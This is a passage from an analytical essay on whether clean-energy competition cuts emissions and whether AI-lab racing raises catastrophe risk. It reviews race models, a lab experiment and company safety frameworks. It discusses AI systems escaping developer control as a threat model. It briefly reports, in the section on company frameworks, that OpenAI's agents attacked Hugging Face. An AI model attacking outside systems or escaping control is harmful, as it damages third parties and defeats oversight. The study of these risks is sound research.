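$$\Delta F = \Delta D - \Delta C = 849 - 887 = -38$$

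Clean generation grew slightly more than demand, so fossil generation fell by 38 TWh, or 0.2 per cent. Solar power alone grew by 636 TWh.

These numbers also make York's estimate for electricity hard to apply to the present. If each new unit of clean power had displaced only a tenth of a unit of fossil power, then without the new clean power, electricity demand would have risen by only about 50 TWh instead of 849. Clean power would have caused nearly all of the growth in the world's demand, which is hard to believe because demand was already growing by hundreds of terawatt-hours a year when solar and wind were tiny. Some rebound is likely, but each new unit of clean power probably displaces well over a tenth of a unit of fossil power.

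Fossil generation fell in 2025, as it had in a few earlier years. Lempriere (2026) reports in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* that Ember considers this the first fall caused by a structural shift to clean power. The fall was small and uneven, though. Fossil generation dropped by 56 TWh in China and 52 TWh in India, which means it rose by about 70 TWh in the rest of the world. Strong hydro output and a mild, wet year that reduced the need for air conditioning also contributed to India's drop.

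### Shares and totals

Ember also reports that renewables overtook coal in 2025, supplying 33.8 per cent of the world's electricity against coal's 33.0 per cent. The effect on the climate depends on total emissions, not on coal's share of electricity. If a country burns the same amount of coal while its electricity use grows by half, coal's share of its electricity falls by a third, but its emissions from coal don't change.

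China shows that coal's share of power generation can fall sharply without a similar fall in the total generated from fossil fuels. The Business Times' *China’s fossil fuel power tips towards annual drop on green boom* (2026) reports that coal's share fell from nearly 70 per cent a decade ago to less than half in the first nine months of 2026. But total generation from coal and gas did not fall in any year of the past decade until 2025. In the first ten months of 2026 it was only 0.1 per cent lower than a year earlier, and a cold end to the year could still lead to an annual rise.

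Electricity also makes up only about 21 per cent of the world's energy consumption (AP, 2026). Furnaces, boilers, ships and most vehicles still burn fuel directly, and a solar farm doesn't displace that fuel until someone replaces the equipment. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, the IEA found that low-emission sources met nearly 60 per cent of the growth in total energy demand in 2025, compared with all of the growth in electricity.

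Fossil fuels supplied the rest, and the IEA estimates that energy-related emissions grew by 0.4 per cent in 2025 to a record of nearly 38.4 billion tonnes. Emissions from burning gas rose most, followed by those from oil. Emissions from coal also edged up, although coal-fired power generation fell. Weather accounted for about half of the increase in emissions from burning fuel. Cold winters in rich countries raised heating demand, and fossil fuels made up for hydropower lost to drought and for weaker winds in Europe.

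The IEA estimates that emissions in 2025 would have been about 3 billion tonnes higher without the solar, wind, nuclear, electric cars and heat pumps deployed since 2019. Solar accounts for half of that reduction. If the estimate is right, emissions would have been about 13 per cent above their 2019 level without these technologies, instead of 5 per cent. But the estimate depends on assumptions about what people would have used instead. If the IEA assumed that these technologies fully displaced fossil fuels, and they actually displaced half as much, the reduction is about 1.5 billion tonnes.

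### The dip of 2026

In 2026, the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut oil supplies from the Gulf. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that emissions from fossil fuels and cement are projected to fall by 0.4 per cent, to 38.2 billion tonnes, with a range from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. Oil emissions are projected to fall by 1.9 per cent and coal emissions to rise by 0.6 per cent. Total emissions are still likely to reach a record, because drought linked to El Niño has worsened fires and forest damage in south-east Asia.

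A fall in emissions that depends on a war may not last. Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist who works on the Global Carbon Budget, told reporters that a rebound is likely "when the oil tensions go away", according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026). Emissions also recovered after the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid lockdowns.

Le Quéré and her colleagues estimate that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Clean technology would have to grow about one and a half times as fast to offset all of them, if demand growth stayed the same and each unit displaced as much as before. CSIRO counts 40 countries that significantly cut their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while their economies grew, up from 22 in the previous decade. The 40 produce 26 per cent of current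 fossil emissions. Some may have made these cuts partly by importing goods instead of making them, which moves emissions abroad rather than preventing them.

China matters most because it emits 32 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide and builds more clean energy than any other country. In 2026, it showed that the amount of fossil fuel displaced by clean energy can change within months. In the first quarter, its emissions rose by 2 per cent because grid operators turned away more wind and solar power, a practice called curtailment. *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026) found that curtailment again caused coal power to rise in the second quarter, despite new solar and wind farms and slower growth in demand. New coal plants and market rules that favour coal also limited how much coal power the new farms displaced. Emissions still fell by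 1 per cent because oil use dropped sharply.

In *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (2026), Myllyvirta reports that China's clean generation grew by 110 TWh in the third quarter, more than twice as much as demand did, and that coal power fell by 3.3 per cent. Less wind and solar power was wasted that quarter. China is still building coal plants at a near-record rate, but each plant runs for fewer hours on average. Running the plants less is better for the climate, though their owners will have a reason to lobby for rules that keep them in use.

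Electric vehicles have also begun to displace oil on a large scale. In the first half of 2026, they saved China more oil than Britain uses in six months. People travelled more than they had a year earlier but burned less fuel, partly because households with both an electric car and a petrol car drove the electric one more. High oil prices encouraged this, so some drivers may switch back when petrol gets cheaper.

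### Emissions from making panels and batteries

Making solar panels takes a lot of electricity, much of it for purifying silicon. In a 2022 report on solar supply chains, the IEA estimated that coal supplied over 60 per cent of that electricity, because so many of the factories are in coal-dependent parts of China. The race to make panels therefore adds emissions before it saves any. But the IEA also found that a panel needs to run for only four to eight months to offset the emissions from its manufacture, and most panels last 25 years or more.

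That payback time depends on displacement. Suppose building the solar farm in Ohio emitted 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the farm's output fully displaces coal power, it offsets those emissions in six months. At half displacement, it takes a year. At one tenth, the upper limit of York's estimate for electricity, it takes five years, and the farm saves 200,000 tonnes over its life instead of the 2.45 million it would save with full displacement. With zero displacement, the farm never offsets the emissions from building it.

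Batteries take longer to offset the emissions from making them. In a 2019 review for IVL, a Swedish environmental institute, Erik Emilsson and Lisbeth Dahllöf estimated that making a battery emits between 61 and 106 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of capacity. At 80 kilograms, making a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery emits nearly 5 tonnes. A petrol car that burns 1,000 litres a year emits about 2.3 tonnes from its exhaust. An electric car that replaces it offsets the battery's emissions in about two years if it runs on very clean power, or in four to five years if charging causes 1.2 tonnes of emissions a year. If a family buys an electric car but drives its petrol car as much as before, the electric car offsets none of the battery's emissions.

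The world totals for 2025 and 2026 already include these emissions. But a country can look cleaner than it is by importing panels and batteries from a country with dirtier factories.

### Which policies raise displacement

The claim that competition in clean energy lowers climate risk is fairly well supported if it means that warming is slower than it would have been with less clean energy. The evidence is strongest for electricity and much weaker for heavy industry, shipping and aviation, where solar panels do little to replace fossil fuels. The claim does not yet hold if it means that the danger is shrinking, because carbon dioxide in the air is still increasing and a war accounts for much of the fall in fossil emissions in 2026. If clean energy turned out to replace little fossil fuel, competition would have given people cheap energy without doing much for the climate.

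York concluded that cheap alternatives aren't enough. "We need actively to suppress fossil fuels if we want to remove them," he told the BBC in *Fossil fuels*. A carbon tax does this by making coal power more expensive, so that cheap solar replaces it instead of running alongside it. The tax also discourages the extra fossil energy use that lower prices would otherwise cause.

Under a binding cap on emissions with tradable permits, a new solar farm frees up permits that another company can use, so total emissions stay the same. Cheap panels reduce emissions under such a cap only if the government lowers it in response, though they make a lower cap easier to meet. Sinn favoured a worldwide cap because it would stop fuel that one country gives up from being burned in another.

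To reduce curtailment, China needs measures such as power lines, storage and market rules that let grids take solar power before coal. Ember estimates that the batteries installed worldwide in 2025 could move 14 per cent of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours. In Chile and Australia the figure was over 50 per cent. Cheaper batteries therefore make cheaper panels more valuable, and the rivalry described in the previous section may help to produce both. China's latest energy plans include new measures against curtailment and suggest that coal plants will be harder to get approved, but they set few new numerical targets.

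The UN climate summit in Turkey in 2026 failed to produce an international agreement on limiting fossil fuels, AP reports, though about 80 countries backed a voluntary pledge to raise electricity's share of energy consumption to 35 per cent by 2035. Electrification lets solar and wind power displace oil and gas in cars and buildings as well as coal in power stations. But the saving is smaller where the extra electricity comes from coal, as the IEA finds for electric cars.

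## Why might competition in frontier AI raise the chance of disaster?

Economists, political scientists and philosophers have modelled both ways an AI race could raise the chance of disaster, by making developers less careful and by making the technology arrive earlier. Their models can't show that AI companies behave this way, but they show which assumptions make a race dangerous and which make it fairly safe.

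All of these models start from a conflict between safety and winning. Tests take time, and chips that run safety experiments can't train a more capable system. A developer's safety tax is the performance, time or money it gives up to make a system safer. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Since much of the harm from an unsafe system is an externality, the company may decide that the delay isn't worth it.

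### Taking less care in order to win

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. Each then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. The team with the highest score wins, where

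$$\text{score} = c - s$$

The winner's AI works with probability $s$, the team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, so it scores 0.6. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.8. The winner's AI then has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

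A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has high enmity even if it admires its competitor.

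The maximum capability $\mu$ determines how much cutting corners can help a team win. Giving up all safety adds one point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that point will rarely change who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, it can turn the weakest team into the winner.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

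If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all $n$ teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth $se$ to the team. But if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of $1/n$, it has made its own AI more dangerous by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

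$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or the teams choose complete safety if this number is above 1.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, again up to a maximum of 1. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. A weak team can win only if its rivals are also weak, and in that case slightly less safety could put it ahead.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, safety depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the two best teams. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to set its safety $\Delta$ below the leader's level $s$. It would then receive $s - \Delta$ on average, compared with $(1 - e)s$ if it let the leader win, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. The two payoffs are equal when $s = \Delta/e$, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a gap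 of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues plot the risk for two and five teams with an enmity of 1. At $\mu = 2$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

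More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. When the teams know nothing, each of two teams has a one in two chance of winning, so it has a strong reason to keep its own AI safe. With five teams, that chance falls to one in five. Another team will usually win, so a team's own carelessness usually won't matter, but it could still turn a defeat into a victory. When the teams know everything, more teams add risk because the best two tend to be closer together. The average gap between them is 0.67 points with two teams and 0.33 with five.

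However, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability varies a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu = 5$, the risk is about 3 per cent with two teams but only 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

The most capable team wins in all of these equilibria, just as it would if every team chose complete safety. The teams give up safety to get ahead, but their rivals do the same, so their ranking doesn't change. They would all be better off if they could agree to be careful.

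Lower enmity also makes the race safer. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk for two teams that know everything falls from 42 to 23 per cent. Bova and colleagues study one way to lower it, a "windfall clause" under which AI companies pledge to donate part of any extremely large profits. Suppose every company pledges half and values each donated dollar at 60 cents. Losing is then less bad compared with winning, because the losers also value the winner's donation. This lowers the enmity that matters for the companies' decisions from 1 to 0.625, and the risk from 42 to 28 per cent. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from such a clause when the competition is most dangerous. But the companies must trust the winner to pay, and a company with an extremely powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts.

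The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that each point of safety lowers the score by a point, even though some safety work could make a system more useful. It also has no timeline, so competition in the model can make the winning AI less safe but can't make it arrive sooner.

### When a small lead does not decide the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let the state with the lower score sometimes win. In their race between two states, state $i$ wins with probability

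$$P_i = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

where $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety, as before, and the $e$ in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718 rather than enmity. The number $m$ measures how decisive the race is. A state that leads by half a point wins 62 per cent of the time if $m$ is 1, and 95 per cent of the time if $m$ is 6. As $m$ grows without limit, the leader always wins, and the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

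More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always rises with decisiveness when states know no one's capability or only their own, unless the risk is already zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck.

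A race is likely to be decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one, and less decisive when researchers still have to search widely for an idea that works. Frontier AI has elements of both. Companies can often improve their systems by using more chips and data, but a new method might still let a company that is behind overtake the leaders.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information tends to make races more dangerous, at least when enmity is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that a race in which nobody knows anything is at least as safe as one in which states know only their own capability, but they find that making capabilities public is often safer than keeping them private. In one simulation with $\mu = 1.44$ and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when $m$ is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

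The results differ because public information has two effects. It makes states compete less when they learn they are far apart, since the laggard is unlikely to catch up, and compete harder when they learn they are close. If even a tiny lead guarantees victory, two equal states have an enormous incentive to cut corners, and the second effect can outweigh the first. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so equal states become more careful. States with private information respond less, because a weak state still doesn't know whether its rival is weak too and keeps taking risks in case it is.

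The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because Armstrong and colleagues also find that public information can be safer when enmity and $\mu$ are both low. If both are 0.5, their formulas give two teams a 67 per cent chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when they are private. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, the two formulas give almost exactly the same risk, about 49 per cent. A government that kept its AI progress secret to prevent a dangerous race would be relying on a result that holds only in some conditions.

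Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build long-range missiles. By 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information about Soviet missiles might have prevented much of this rush. But the information revealed by the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, sped up the race to launch satellites. The launch publicly showed the United States that it was slightly behind, and the country gave new priority to its delayed satellite programme, launching a satellite four months after Sputnik.

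These cases show that governments respond to what they believe about their rivals, but the cases are weak evidence about accidents, because neither race ended in the kind of technological disaster the model describes. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose them to illustrate the theory rather than test it.

Their other main result concerns accidents by the loser. In the basic model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. That seems too optimistic, because a system that comes second could also escape control or help someone make a weapon. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, the chance of disaster for the two teams in the table that know nothing rises from 0 to 50 per cent. The risk rises because each team's care still sets it back just as far in the race, but now prevents only half of the danger.

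### More firms and less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of companies affects safety. In the model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

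They also find that a company can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of companies racing is below a critical level. Above that level, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches.

In a hypothetical race between four companies, AGI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 100 billion dollars, and if there is one, every company loses 150 billion. Even a company that was certain to win would lose 25 billion on average. But a company that drops out while the others continue still bears the loss if there is a disaster, so it loses 75 billion on average. If it stays in and has a one in four chance of winning, it loses 62.5 billion on average, assuming that its decision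 doesn't change the risk. Staying in is therefore better for each company, although all four would prefer that nobody built AGI.

This could explain why some leaders of AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that slows everyone down would let them slow down without falling behind. But a company might also ask for rules because it expects them to hurt smaller competitors, so such requests don't show that the model is right.

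Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies are competing. Above the critical number of companies, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, while below it they can make AGI safer because companies spend some of the money on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a market with few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, though this would also give a few companies a lot of power.

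In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition may lead companies to release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also lead them to wait so they can learn from their rivals' experiments.

### How much danger is a month worth?

Gan holds each laboratory's safety effort fixed and asks how fast the laboratory will develop AI. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. They use 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. If the laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

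At each moment, the hazard from an AI system is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is the system's capability and $\dot{F}$ is how fast it rises. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of running a system at that level, and $k(F)$ is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. The variable $S$ is what safety researchers have learned so far. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research lowers the hazard at every later level by almost two-thirds.

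Going slower therefore exposes people to each dangerous system for longer, but it also lets researchers learn more before the next one arrives. When the laboratories race, one more month adds 2.6 per cent of hazard through exposure and removes 10.8 per cent through knowledge, a net saving of 8.3 per cent (figures are rounded). Gan calls this the value of a month, $V$.

These percentages refer to cumulative hazard $H$, not to percentage points of probability. The probability of catastrophe is $P = 1 - e^{-H}$. If that probability is 75 per cent, lowering $H$ by 0.083 raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to about 27 per cent.

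Consider what happens if one of $N$ laboratories waits a little longer while the others carry on:

1. Only one of the $N$ systems slows down, so the total hazard falls by $V/N$ for each month of delay. All of the laboratories benefit, but the one that waits counts only its own benefit.
2. The laboratory receives its profits later, which costs it the monthly discount rate $r$.
3. It also becomes less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership, which costs it $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$. Here $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves a laboratory's odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain.

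The laboratory waits only if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs. Multiplying everything by $N$ gives

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. For three laboratories, he uses $r = 0.25$ per cent a month, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$. The hurdle is 0.75 per cent plus 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent a month. With this $\kappa$, a laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

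Now suppose that one rule binds all three laboratories. If they all wait a month, none falls behind, and together they take the whole reduction in hazard into account. The only cost is later profit, so they wait whenever $V$ is at least 0.25 per cent. The three together would therefore accept a month's delay that reduces the hazard by 2 per cent, although no racing laboratory would accept it alone.

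Gan calculates how fast the laboratories would go in each situation. He also separately removes the two causes of racing, which are the contest for the prize and the hazard that each laboratory imposes on the others but doesn't take into account.

| Situation | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between three laboratories | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
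| Contest, but each laboratory fully counts its own hazard | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| No contest, but uncounted hazard | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research, but the takeoff period still ends after 69 months, mainly because the laboratories' total computing power keeps doubling every six months. A rule that could delay the end by at most a year would help much less, giving a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

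### Is the prize or the uncounted hazard to blame?

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 per cent. The share of that drop attributed to the contest between laboratories depends on the order in which Gan makes two changes. If he removes the contest first, the chance falls from 75 to 12 per cent, so the contest seems to account for 91 per cent of the drop. If he first makes laboratories count the risk they impose on others, the chance falls from 75 to 33 per cent. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6 per cent, so the contest seems to account for only 39 per cent of the drop. The average of the two estimates is 65 per cent.

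The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard from its own speed will accept three times as much hazard for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize. The contest therefore adds 7.5 per cent to the hurdle when laboratories ignore the hazard to others, but only 2.5 per cent when they count it. Neither order is more correct, so no single percentage can measure how much of the danger comes from the contest.

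A government could try to make laboratories take more of the hazard into account, for example by making them liable for harm to others, or to reduce the reward for being first. In Gan's baseline, either measure would lower the risk a lot if it worked perfectly, and removing the reward would lower it more.

### These numbers are not estimates of real risk

Gan's inputs are illustrative judgements. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes other inputs himself, such as the size of the prize. The results show what follows from these assumptions and are not a forecast that a real AI race has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

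The contest's large share of the hurdle also follows partly from an assumption. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research, and chooses $\kappa$ to match. Later profits and uncounted hazard can explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 per cent, so he attributes the rest to the contest. But a real laboratory might spend that much because its leaders think the danger is small, in which case he would be attributing the effect of their optimism to competitive pressure.

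When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race instead of 75 per cent, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month. Under this assumption, a shared rule lowers the chance from 25 to about 4 per cent. Competition accounts for 69 per cent of this reduction if he removes it first, 20 per cent if he removes it second, and 44 per cent on average.

If the chance that a full-speed race ends in catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, no value of $\kappa$ makes the laboratories choose the assumed speed. They would go faster than that even without a contest, to get their profits sooner. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at between 5 and 10 per cent. These surveys don't cover a full-speed takeoff specifically, which is probably more dangerous than the average future, so they don't refute his baseline. But someone who puts the risk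 of a full-speed race at only 10 per cent can't use his calculation to blame the contest.

The most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. If safety research taught nothing, each month of delay would only add exposure to danger, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also counts danger only until the end of the takeoff period. If the danger continued, a slower takeoff would have the added benefit of leaving researchers better prepared for what came next, but reaching the end of takeoff would no longer bring safety.

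His common rule is also not necessarily the best one for society. It maximises the laboratories' expected gains and leaves out the people who would die in a catastrophe and the patients or customers who would benefit from better AI. Counting the deaths would favour going more slowly, while counting the benefits lost to delay would favour going faster.

### What happens if only one laboratory slows down?

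Gan, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, finds that more competitors make the race more dangerous. With two laboratories, the hurdle is 5 per cent a month and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four, these rise to 10.6 per cent and 81 per cent. These calculations assume that an extra laboratory adds no hazard by itself, so the higher risk comes entirely from laboratories choosing to go faster. If each new laboratory also brings its own hazard, some laboratories may choose to go more slowly, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

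If just one of three laboratories adopts the speed of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule. This partly supports the argument that pausing alone is futile. The rivals slow down rather than speed up, but not enough to make the race safe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They find that one company's credible commitment to caution can lead its competitors to slow down and leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, when three laboratories compete, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than three times what a laboratory would be worth without it, and by speeding up if the prize is smaller. They slow down for a large prize because the other laboratory's restraint makes them more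 likely to win it, so they have less reason to risk it for a little more speed. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary, where a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals.

Each laboratory in Gan's model also chooses one speed for the whole period and can't react to the others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow two firms to change speed at any time and find that both may pause while their systems are only slightly more advanced than safety research can handle.

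## What evidence is there that competition weakens safety at AI companies?

The models in the previous section assume that developers give up safety to get ahead. Very few researchers have tested this assumption on people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested it with an online game that 340 people completed in pairs. Each player played a company racing a competitor for "technological supremacy".

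### A race for a two-pound prize

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points straight away:

| Your choice | Points if your rival plays Safe | Points if your rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race could be expected to last nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth two pounds, and players who tied split the prize.

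Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

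In a nine-round race in the 90 per cent group, two players who always play Safe tie and get 59 points each. Two who always play Unsafe also tie, but can expect only about 7 points each. But a player whose rival always plays Safe can win the whole prize by playing Unsafe just once, and can expect about 99 points. Both players would gain from an agreement to play Safe, but each would be tempted to break it.

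Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both were wrong. People were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with 60 per cent, and the risks they took in a separate gamble didn't predict how they played. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other groups. When they adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the 10 per cent group and the others is no longer statistically significant.

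They then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. At that ratio, someone who plays Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would play it 70 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one. But in a regression that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start, the odds rise by only about a third for a player who has just played Safe, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. People also copy each other's last move in repeated games that aren't races, so the copying may have little to do with wanting to win.

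The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, being one step further behind raises the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third, but only if both players have just played Safe. This effect is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the regression leaves out each player's first move. In simpler regressions, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to play Unsafe.

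Every player had a rival, so without a comparison group racing alone towards a fixed target, the experiment can't show that having a rival makes people take more risks. It also left out shared risk, because a setback hurt only the player who took the chance. An AI company that ignores the harm it might do to others has even less reason to be careful than these players had. But an AI company has customers, lawyers and regulators to worry about, while the players were anonymous and stood to lose a few pounds. The players could also see their exact risk on the screen, unlike any AI company.

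### What companies write about their competitors

Companies have written down some of their reactions to rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company will test its most advanced systems and what it will do if one proves dangerous.

When OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it announced that it may adjust the framework's requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The framework requires strong safeguards for a system that could, for example, greatly help someone build a biological weapon. If a system reaches the higher "Critical" level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. Fortune (2025) reports that the statement about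 other developers drew criticism.

OpenAI set conditions for adjusting its safeguards in response to another developer's unprotected system. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, and then acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's reason for allowing adjustments is that an unprotected system elsewhere raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can lower it.

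That reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected system, OpenAI's refusal to give it prevents little harm. But if AI systems may escape their developers' control, a second poorly guarded system adds its own danger, regardless of the first. Under the clause, one careless developer could also lead a more careful one to lower its standards, though not to the same level.

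Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company does little good if less careful ones carry on. Gan's model partly supports this argument (see the previous section).

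These two policies are the most direct evidence that competition affects safety decisions, because the companies themselves cite competition as a reason. But a company that wants to drop an expensive promise may find it more respectable to blame its rivals than its costs. A policy that permits a company to lower its safeguards also doesn't show that the company has lowered them. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, so outsiders should be able to tell whether competition has led it to lower its safeguards.

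The clause may also change. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August 2026, however, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Other evidence in the same documents suggests that safety has not simply declined. In 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models might help novices make biological weapons, several companies released the models with extra safeguards, even while competing hard with one another. But it is difficult to check how closely companies follow their safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues call the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain because outside assessments are rare and there is no standard external audit. They also cite a study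 that found companies had kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

### Two expert assessments

Bengio and colleagues conclude that competition worsens the conflict between speed and safety. More than 100 experts contributed to their report, so it is a good guide to what specialists consider plausible. But the report reviews existing research and doesn't measure how competition changed safety work at any company, so it adds no new observations to the few that exist.

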